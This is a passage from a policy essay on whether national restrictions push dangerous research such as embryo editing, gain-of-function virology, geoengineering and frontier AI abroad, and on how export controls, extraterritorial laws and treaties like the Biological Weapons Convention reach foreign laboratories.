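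Funding delays could also drive scientists away. California Healthline's *Scientists Concerned About Delays of Proposition 71 Funds Choose Singapore Lab* reports that Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, two geneticists at the National Cancer Institute, chose Singapore over Stanford because the lawsuits had held up California's money.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US pause on funding for some virus experiments is the case most relevant to dangerous research, and it is among the least studied. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later allowed ten of them to resume.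 In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing such proposals individually.

The pause affected some research abroad, because NIH funds foreign laboratories. Ron Fouchier, who studies how bird flu could spread between mammals, had to stop an American-funded project in Rotterdam. He could still do work that the Dutch authorities permitted, but he needed other funding. A country's funding rules can therefore apply in places where its voters and inspectors have no authority. The American order of May 2025 on dangerous research uses the same power over money sent abroad.

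During the pause, scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology built hybrid viruses by combining parts of different bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. NIH decided that the pause did not cover these experiments, because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous to people. Critics dispute that decision. The project had begun before the pause, so it is not evidence that the pause caused research to move to China.

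Nobody knows how much research the pause displaced, if any. To find out, someone would have to decide which experiments qualify as gain-of-function, then count comparable ones abroad before, during and after the pause. With only 21 projects halted at first, even a large shift would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Some experiments may also have gone unpublished, especially in military laboratories.

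### Embryo research in Mexico and China

Individual experiments have clearly crossed borders. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, treated a woman carrying a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. The mutation was in the DNA of her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Zhang's team moved the main genetic material from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised it. A boy was born in April 2016.

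The team made the embryo in New York but transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required researchers to get its permission for such procedures since 2001 and had never granted it. Congress later barred them outright through the annual budget provision on modified embryos. Zhang said that Mexico had "no rules", but Mexican legal scholars replied that its health regulations allowed research of this kind only to treat infertility. Weak enforcement may therefore have mattered as much as the law itself.

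There were other cases. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, describe several American scientists who took embryo work to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law. The Ukrainian clinic attracted patients from the United States, Israel and Spain. A fertility procedure is easy to relocate because it needs only a small team and an equipped clinic, and patients will travel for it.

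In the second example, a researcher faced a restriction and also had a practical reason to go abroad. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, then at the Salk Institute in California, wanted to study how human cells develop inside monkey embryos, partly in the hope of one day growing human organs in animals. NIH would not fund such experiments. He worked with Weizhi Ji's group in Kunming, China, and they published their results in 2021. They had injected human stem cells into 132 monkey embryos, three of which were still developing after 19 days.

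Spanish press reports said the team had gone to China to avoid legal obstacles. But Ji's group also had a large monkey colony and rare skill at growing monkey embryos outside the womb, so Izpisua Belmonte might have chosen Kunming even if NIH had been willing to pay.

### Balloons in Sweden and Mexico

Two climate-engineering projects met opposition within two years of each other, and only one moved elsewhere. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), led by scientists at Harvard, planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. Its first flight, due in northern Sweden in June 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and the Swedish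 Space Corporation cancelled the flight.

The Harvard team could physically have launched the balloon from many other places, but it never did, even though no law had stopped it. The university ended the project in 2024. University scientists depend on donors, colleagues and a good reputation, so moving to a country where fewer people would object might have hurt them more than giving up.

In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking permission. After journalists reported this, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. Within weeks the company was launching balloons in Nevada. It sold "cooling credits" to customers, and its first flights carried no instruments to measure the effect, so this was hardly research.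 Still, an activity that needs only a balloon and a canister of gas can quickly move to another country.

### Threats and departures in AI

AI companies have often warned that regulation would make them leave. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI argued that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt them. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was not tested. California passed a milder law on frontier AI in 2025, and the leading developers did not move their headquarters out of the state in response.

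Companies have withheld products more often than they have moved research. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU several months later than in the United States, and in 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its models there because of uncertainty about the rules. Neither decision shows that AI development left Europe, and most of it was already elsewhere.

The clearest cases of research moving abroad have involved rules on trade and investment, not safety. In 2025 the Chinese start-up Manus moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore, after American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI had complicated its funding. The same year, journalists described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models there on American chips that they could not buy at home. These episodes suggest that a company can move a small team or a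 training run within weeks if suitable computers are available. They provide little evidence about whether a company with thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars in American data centres could do the same.

This evidence consists of individual episodes, without the kind of counts that exist for stem cells. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, since a credible threat to leave may weaken a bill and they lose nothing by making one. Past threats are therefore weak evidence that restrictions drive research elsewhere. But no democracy has yet banned frontier AI research, so companies' decisions to stay under mild rules are equally weak evidence that they would stay under strict ones.

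### Gene editing and two effects that cross borders

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt made the broadest measurement of scientists' moves, tracking more than 100,000 gene-editing researchers through the addresses on about 120,000 papers published between 2002 and 2021. They also scored the strictness of 39 countries' rules on gene editing. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing method introduced in 2012, gave scientists a new reason to seek looser rules, so they tested whether moves towards permissive countries increased after that year.

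Strict rules did affect where researchers moved, but only slightly. After 2012, each extra point of strictness in the destination country, on a scale of about five points, reduced moves between a pair of countries by roughly 0.03 researchers a year. By this estimate, Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 researchers between 2012 and 2019, or about four a year. Scientists in an unrelated field showed no such change. Strict countries also had fewer patent applications after 2012 than looser ones, and there was weaker evidence that they had fewer clinical trials.

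The study cannot fully separate the effect of regulation from other things that attract researchers to a country. China and the United States both score as permissive, but they also offer gene-editing researchers large laboratories and plenty of money. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt adjust for national wealth, research spending and the quality of universities, but not for everything that might have changed after 2012. Their strictness scores also rely heavily on rules about embryos, which matter little to someone who edits wheat or mice. The results could therefore hide a larger effect among the few scientists whose work the rules restrict.

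Governments have a reason to loosen their rules if researchers leave for more permissive countries, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. The same paper describes an opposing effect, in which a scandal in a permissive country can turn the public elsewhere against the research. To test this, the two political scientists surveyed 1,075 Americans in July 2020. Some read only a neutral description of gene editing. Others also read an invented news story about genetically altered babies, modelled on He Jiankui's experiment in China and set in the United States, Britain or China.

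A foreign scandal did about as much damage as an American one. The story set in the United States lowered support for funding gene-editing research and for patients' access to treatments, and trust in American scientists, each by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Both versions set abroad also significantly reduced support for research funding, and the one set in China reduced trust in American scientists too.

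None of the stories increased demand for stricter regulation, perhaps because most respondents already wanted it. The experiment therefore shows that a scandal abroad can reduce public support, but not that it leads voters to demand tighter laws. It also measured opinions only minutes after people had read an invented story, and real anger may fade.

South Korea tightened its rules on cloning research after a famous scientist, Hwang Woo-suk, turned out to have faked his results. Some Korean scientists later moved their laboratories to the United States, China and Qatar to continue their work.

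### What kinds of research move easily

The table compares these cases. It probably exaggerates how often restricted research moves abroad, because the news covers an experiment that moves to Mexico but not one that a scientist quietly abandons.

| Restriction | Did research move? | How much | How well this is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limit on federal stem-cell funding, 2001–2009 | Partly, mainly the derivation of new lines | American output 35–40% below expectations, mostly recovered by 2007; the share that moved abroad is unknown | Several studies, which disagree |
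| Strict national rules on gene editing, after 2012 | Slightly | Germany lost about 31 researchers in 2012–2019 | One working paper |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | Unknown | 21 projects halted at first, ten later resumed | No count of similar work abroad |
| US approval requirement for mitochondrial replacement | Yes | One birth in 2016, and other work in Mexico and Ukraine | Well documented, but only as single cases |
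| US refusal to fund human-monkey embryo research | Yes | One project, with 132 embryos | Well documented, though the motive was mixed |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx in Sweden, 2021 | No | None | Well documented |
| Mexico's announced ban on solar geoengineering, 2023 | Yes | One start-up with a few balloons | Well documented |
| AI safety rules in California and the EU | No known move by a leading developer | None known | Scattered episodes; no strict rule yet tested |

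Research moved most easily when it needed few people and little equipment, or when a foreign partner already had the equipment. An embryo can be carried in a flask of liquid nitrogen, and a cell line can be sent by courier. Moving was also easier for researchers who did not depend on the people who objected for money or goodwill. Make Sunsets had paying customers and Zhang had patients, but the SCoPEx team answered to a university.

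By these standards, high-containment virology should be hard to move, because it needs expensive laboratories, trained staff and permits to ship dangerous organisms. But a scientist can email a virus's genetic sequence, and a well-equipped laboratory abroad can rebuild many viruses from it. The most likely form of displacement is therefore a collaboration in which the restricted experiment takes place abroad while the American or European scientist stays at home.

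Engineers can send frontier AI software anywhere and run it on distant computers, but the largest training runs need more chips than most countries have. A company that left the United States would therefore have few countries to choose from, and the one it chose might also depend on American chips.

How much research moves also depends on the type of restriction. A limit on public funding leaves scientists free to find other money at home, as many American stem-cell researchers did. Under a ban, those who want to continue have to move or break the law, so displacement could be larger than the stem-cell studies suggest. In the earlier example, though, more than two-thirds of the work would have to leave before a ban backfired. Researchers have not found displacement near that level in any field whose output they measured, but none of those fields faced a ban with long prison terms.

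## National laws that reach research abroad

A legislature has some power over research in other countries, including the collaborations that often move restricted work across borders. It can punish its own people for taking part, attach conditions to money it sends abroad, withhold equipment that foreign laboratories need, or bar products from its market if their makers ignore its rules. The effect depends on how much the foreign laboratory needs the person, the money, the equipment or the market.

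### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

The *Lotus* case of 1927 is the classic statement of the rule that a state may make law for conduct abroad but not enforce it there. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas that had killed eight Turks. The judges gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but governments now usually expect a state to show some recognised link to the conduct. The main ones are these:

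- Territory: a state may regulate acts on its own soil, including an act that begins there and ends abroad.
- Nationality: a state may bind its citizens and companies wherever they are. The American crime of developing biological weapons applies to Americans anywhere, though it covers only work intended for weapons.
- Effects: a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts have used this ground against foreign cartels since 1945. An escaped virus would have such effects, but it is unsettled whether a small risk of an escape is enough.
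- Protection: a state may punish foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions, such as counterfeiting its currency. A government could argue that superintelligence belongs here, and others would probably dispute it.
- Universality: any state may try a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, whoever commits them and wherever. Dangerous research is not among them.

None of these grounds lets police make arrests in another country. When Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make amends, even though any state could have tried him. Extradition is the lawful route, but it normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a request would tend to fail where the foreign rules on research are looser.

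### German scientists and foreign stem cells

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids research that uses up human embryos. In 2002 parliament added a Stem Cell Act, which let scientists import embryonic stem cells only with a licence and only if the cells were derived abroad before 1 January 2002. Anyone who used such cells without a licence risked up to three years in prison.

The act applied abroad through Germany's general criminal code. A person in Germany who helps with something done abroad can be punished as an accessory, even if it is legal there. A biologist in Bonn who advised a Swedish team working on cells derived in 2004 might therefore have committed a crime, even though the team had not. The code also covers offences that German officials commit abroad while on duty, and many German professors are civil servants.

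The German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, warned in 2006 that this threat was isolating German scientists from international projects. No scientist is known to have gone to prison for a foreign collaboration. The law affected researchers through fear and legal advice, as most criminal law probably does.

On 11 April 2008 the German parliament voted 346 to 228 to amend the Stem Cell Act. The amendment moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the act, including its penalties, to cells located in Germany, so scientists no longer risked penalties under it for work on cells abroad. Parliament did not change the Embryo Protection Act, so a scientist in Germany who helps a foreign team derive new cell lines may still be taking a legal risk.

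For six years, German law obstructed the kind of cross-border partnership that had been common in American stem-cell research. But the law applied only to people in Germany or working for the German state, so the Swedish team could find another partner.

Restricting what a country's citizens and residents may do abroad is more effective when a foreign laboratory cannot easily replace them. In October 2022 the US government barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Within days, American engineers stopped work at several Chinese companies that relied on them.

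### American money in Wuhan

Congress funds NIH, and NIH can set conditions on how grantees use its money, including abroad. In 2014, NIH awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant for research on bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over the next five years. NIH had no direct contract with the institute and relied on EcoHealth to supervise it.

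The grant required EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH at once if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported the result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported it in a 2018 progress report. EcoHealth's fifth-year report arrived almost two years late, and the health department's inspector general later criticised NIH for failing to follow up. NIH also asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, but the laboratory never supplied them.

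According to NIH, the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. The failure of oversight still matters here because it shows that a grant condition gives the funder a right to information but no inspector to go in and get it. In 2023 the health department imposed its heaviest penalty, barring the Wuhan institute from federal money for ten years, and in doing so gave up any further influence over the laboratory.

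In his executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, President Trump told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and in any other country without adequate oversight. Congress had already restricted funding for research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern in 2022.

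The order also requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to certify that they do not run, join or fund such research in countries with inadequate oversight. An institution that breaks the rule can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. For example, a university in Boston that used a private donation to pay for a forbidden experiment in Kunming would risk all its federal grants in the field.

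Implementation has been uneven. NIH stopped issuing new grants that passed money on to foreign partners, and planned to fund each partner directly through separate awards. It also suspended dozens of pathogen studies in the summer of 2025, including work on tuberculosis. But by February 2026 it was still waiting for the overdue policy that was meant to define dangerous research and the oversight it needs. A strict definition of adequate oversight would exclude nearly every country, since almost none has a law on dual-use research.

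### Chips made abroad under American law

The Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence for goods that leave the United States. Most of the best AI chips, however, are made outside the country. The Californian company Nvidia designs them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

The foreign direct product rule closes this gap. It applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. In 2020 the department used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it. In October 2022 it extended the rule to advanced AI chips and supercomputers in China.

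The United States can enforce the rule without inspecting Taiwanese factories, because a manufacturer there would lose more by giving up American tools than by losing a Chinese customer. Fines also help enforce it. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives covered by the rule to Huawei.

The controls on China have since loosened and tightened again. In January 2026 the department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to pass checks. Each chip also incurred a 25 per cent tariff when it passed through the United States.

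The United States approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

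China then proved more reluctant than the United States to allow the sales. Its government wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* also reports that Washington never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

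A Chinese company can avoid a ban on buying chips by renting them in another country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November meant to stop this. Exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and about twenty other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would begin. The limit would therefore hinder frontier training but still allow smaller work.

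The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive the chips without a licence if they meet reporting requirements.

These controls show how far a national law can reach, but they serve mainly to keep a rival behind. They limit how many chips a Chinese laboratory can buy, however safely it works, and set no limit for American laboratories.

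### Selling AI in Europe

The European Union has few frontier developers but about 450 million potential customers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU, so that regulators have someone there to deal with. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

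However, the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research and systems used only for military purposes. A company could train a dangerous model in Texas and use it there to design its successor without being subject to the act, as long as it kept both models off the European market.

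The effect on foreign laboratories is therefore indirect. A company that plans to sell in Europe has to keep records of training and run safety tests, which is easiest during development. Several American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code that commits them to assess risks before release, but Meta refused to sign. Companies can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta and Google have done, and continue the research.

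### Chips for countries with comparable laws

S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would use access to American hardware to press other countries to change their laws. Sanders introduced it in March 2026, six months before his superintelligence bill. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws providing a list of protections. Section 4 would then bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without "comparable" laws.

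The table compares the main protections with laws that already exist abroad.

| What the laws must ensure | Nearest existing example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The government approves AI products before release | China, where many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register | The EU relies mostly on developers' own assessments |
| Workers share the gains, and policies prevent job losses from AI | None comes close | The bill sets no measure of success |
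| Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre | Switzerland, where many municipalities vote on zoning | Elsewhere, national governments can often overrule a local refusal |
| No subsidy for data centres | Unclear | Many countries offer tax breaks, and the bill does not define a subsidy |
| No higher electricity bills, and no harm to the climate or environment | Partial rules in several countries | Almost any large data centre uses enough power to fail a strict test |
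| Union jobs with strong labour standards | The Nordic countries | They rely mainly on collective agreements, while the bill requires statutes or regulations |

Read strictly, the bill would disqualify every country. The United States would not qualify either, because the export bar would begin on the day of enactment, before Congress had written the domestic laws that serve as the standard. Allies would immediately lose their supply of AI hardware.

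Under a looser reading, Switzerland or Denmark might qualify after some new legislation. But the bill does not define "comparable", set out a procedure for judging it or allow a waiver. The commerce secretary would therefore have to decide country by country, and the next secretary could reject a foreign law that the previous one had accepted.

Local consent is the most unusual of these conditions, because it would make chip exports depend on whether residents abroad have a say. Britain would probably fail, since its government approved a data centre at Abbots Langley, near London, in 2025 that the district council had refused. The Netherlands might do better. Meta abandoned a large data centre it had planned in Zeewolde after opponents of the project made gains in the 2022 local elections.

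The condition could be meaningless in a closed autocracy. China could give neighbourhood committees the power to refuse a data centre by statute, and then control the committees. The bill requires that communities be "empowered" but does not mention competitive elections. American officials would have to judge from outside whether a village in Guizhou was free to refuse. The American data-centre votes suggest that even a genuine local vote would be a weak safeguard against dangerous research.

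The foreign direct product rule has applied mainly to shipments to listed countries and companies, so a French company might still buy chips directly from a factory in Taiwan unless the Commerce Department extended the rule to the whole world.

Other American plans have sorted countries by how closely they are allied with the United States. The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips and capped sales to most other countries (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The Trump administration abandoned it before its main requirements took effect. A bipartisan chip bill of 2026 would require officials to certify that buyers will not support an adversary's military or intelligence services, and would speed up exports to allies, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Some researchers have proposed certifying whole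 jurisdictions by their AI safety rules alone, which would be a clearer version of the idea in S. 4214.

### Preventing superintelligence anywhere

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much vaguer about other countries than about American companies. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Roll Call reports that the new AI department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements. The summary gives no deadline and no test that a foreign country must meet, so a president who disliked the policy could probably comply by holding a few meetings.

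A domestic charter requirement might have more effect abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. If this covers foreign sellers, a Chinese developer would need American permission to sell advanced AI in the United States.

Casar acknowledges that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. S. 4214 quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Under the newer bill, the American pause would start at once, before any agreement. The United States would have less to offer in negotiations because it would already have stopped, but it would still have the chips, and its request might be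 more credible.

### Substitutes and smugglers

The most common objection is that other countries will replace whatever the United States withholds. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two precedents. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through publications and free software, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. American control of satellite navigation led Europe and China to build their own systems, even though Europe was an ally.

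Both examples support the objection, but they differ in timing. Software can spread around the world in a day, while China took about 25 years to complete its satellite system. Chips are closer to the satellite case because the most advanced ones require machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. Export controls on chips can therefore delay China by years, though each new restriction gives it more reason to build a replacement. The controls are much less effective against AI models that anyone can download.

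The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. In the six months to May 2026, the US government licensed the export of more than six times that many. If all those chips had been delivered, licensed exports would have weakened the controls more than smuggling did. A legislature that wants a lasting restriction would have to limit the executive's power to grant licences, as well as pay for more inspectors.

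### Retaliation and people without a vote

Other governments can use the same methods. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after the November rule. The ministry has strong measures available. In October 2025 it announced that certain goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It suspended that rule within weeks under a truce with Washington.

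Allies also resist laws that reach abroad. In 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban after five months. A rule shared among supplier countries is less likely to meet this resistance, because the buyer cannot play one supplier off against another. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American pressure.

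The remaining objection is that these laws affect foreigners without their consent. A Malaysian business that loses access to chips had no vote for the American officials who made that decision, and S. 4214 would make its access depend partly on American ideas about unions and subsidies. The usual reply is that a country may choose what it sells and what research it pays for, and that foreigners can go elsewhere. This is convincing for a grant, since nobody is entitled to American research money, but less so when a handful of companies supply the whole world. Voters can also reply that foreign laboratories expose them to risks without their consent, so the moral claim applies in both directions.

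An American order of June 2026 shows how broad the effects can be. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and international access to the more widely used model did not return until 1 July. American voters had little more say than foreign ones, because the department acted by letter, under powers Congress had granted in 2018, and published no criteria.

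## Treaties and moratoria between states

A country can deny chips or grants to a foreign laboratory without the consent of the laboratory's government. A treaty requires that consent, but once a state has ratified it, the treaty binds the state whether or not its government was elected, and continues to bind it under later governments. UN declarations and most international moratoria are weaker because states may lawfully ignore them.

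Citizens of a closed autocracy have no say in these agreements. Whether an agreement restricts research there depends on whether the rulers have their own reasons to accept it and whether other states could detect cheating.

### Why rulers restrain research without a vote

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that his team had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Chinese rules already forbade this but carried little penalty. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that guidelines from 2003 banned placing edited embryos in a womb but contained no penalties. A separate rule on fertility treatment let officials fine a clinic up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300.

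A Chinese court nevertheless sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, according to *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) by Xinhua, the state news agency. His team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* reports that many legal experts thought the court had stretched a law meant for dangerous medical procedures.

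China then tightened its rules in three steps:

- In December 2020 the standing committee of the National People's Congress, whose members face no competitive elections, made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. China Daily gives the maximum sentence as seven years.
- In July 2024 the science ministry issued an ethics guideline that bars all clinical research on heritable editing, according to Wei (2024), in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*.
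- In May 2026 the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) took effect. A hospital that tests a prohibited technique on patients faces a fine of at least 1 million yuan, and the people responsible face a ban from such research for ten years to life. Inspectors may enter the premises, copy records and seize equipment.

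No Chinese citizen voted on any of this. The closest thing to public participation was a consultation on draft rules under the new regulation. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that the health regulator published the draft on 19 April and accepted comments for about a week.

Under China's ban on heritable editing, scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they stop within 14 days, and the 2026 regulation applies only inside China. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, doubts that local officials enforce research rules evenly. Still, on paper China now restricts heritable editing about as firmly as most democracies do.

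Reputation was probably one motive. More than 300 scientists signed a statement condemning the experiment, and Sixth Tone interprets the prosecution as a message of zero tolerance. Chinese biologists depend on foreign journals and partners, who might have shunned them if the government had not acted. Rulers may also fear an accident at home, or distrust a project that outsiders control. In August 2025 the military government of Burkina Faso shut down Target Malaria, a foreign-funded project, days after it had released genetically modified mosquitoes there. Local groups had campaigned against the project.

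In both countries the government stopped research it had little stake in. A government has much less reason to stop research it wants for itself, such as work on weapons or frontier AI. To get it to stop, other states have to offer something in return, usually their own restraint.

### When a treaty enforces itself

There is no world government to force a state to join a treaty or punish it for leaving. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett therefore asks when a treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

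Suppose twenty states could each stop a dangerous line of research. A state that stops loses 3.5 units of benefit and gives every state, itself included, 1 unit of safety. If all twenty stop, each has a net gain of 20 − 3.5 = 16.5 units, but a state that stops alone has a net loss of 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 units.

At least four states must stop the research together for each to gain, and with four, each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by keeping the moratorium, so they resume the research and the state that left loses its 0.5. A treaty with four members is therefore stable. With five members, each gains 1.5, but a member that leaves gets 4, because the other four still gain by keeping the moratorium. The treaty stays at four members out of twenty, although all twenty would be far better off if everyone joined.

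If stopping costs 18.5 units instead, nineteen states join, but each gains only half a unit. Barrett concludes that such treaties tend to attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

A well-designed treaty can change these incentives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred members from trading those chemicals with non-members and later paid poorer members to comply. Every UN member state joined. A treaty without such penalties or payments has to rely on the threat that other states will resume the activity if one does.

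In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett also distinguishes problems by how many states have to take part. Eradicating smallpox required every country, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. Deflecting an asteroid would require only one capable country. Laboratory accidents fall in between. Each state that improves its safety removes some risk, so an agreement among the few states with the most laboratories would be worth having even if no others joined.

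When a single success or release could harm everyone, every state capable of causing one has to hold back, which is easier if there are few such states. Only a handful of states could test a nuclear weapon in 1963, and few could train frontier AI today, but dozens have laboratories that could alter a virus. The temptation to leave an agreement can also be much larger than in Barrett's example if the first state to succeed gains a lasting advantage, as in the race model described earlier.

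The table lists the main agreements on dangerous research and related activities.

| Agreement | What it restricts | Who has accepted it | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | About 125 states, but not China or France | Members' own satellites, air samples and other instruments |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | 189 states | Yearly declarations; no inspectors |
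| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 178 ratifications by 2025; not in force | About 300 monitoring stations; inspections only once in force |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning, 2005 | All human cloning that offends human dignity; not binding | 84 states for, 34 against, 37 abstaining | None |
| Biodiversity convention's geoengineering decision, 2010 | Climate engineering that may affect biodiversity; not binding | Adopted by consensus; the United States is not a member | None |
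| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Fertilising the ocean, except for approved research | A handful of states; not in force | National permits |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | No experiments; members must manage laboratory risks | Not yet open for signature | Members' own reports |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because he thought their effects were too unpredictable to be useful. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It now has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

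The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not ban research as such. A laboratory may hold anthrax to test a vaccine, and may make a virus more transmissible if the purpose is peaceful. Whether an experiment is legal depends largely on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

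The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) puts the deaths at 70. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the secret police removed hospital records.

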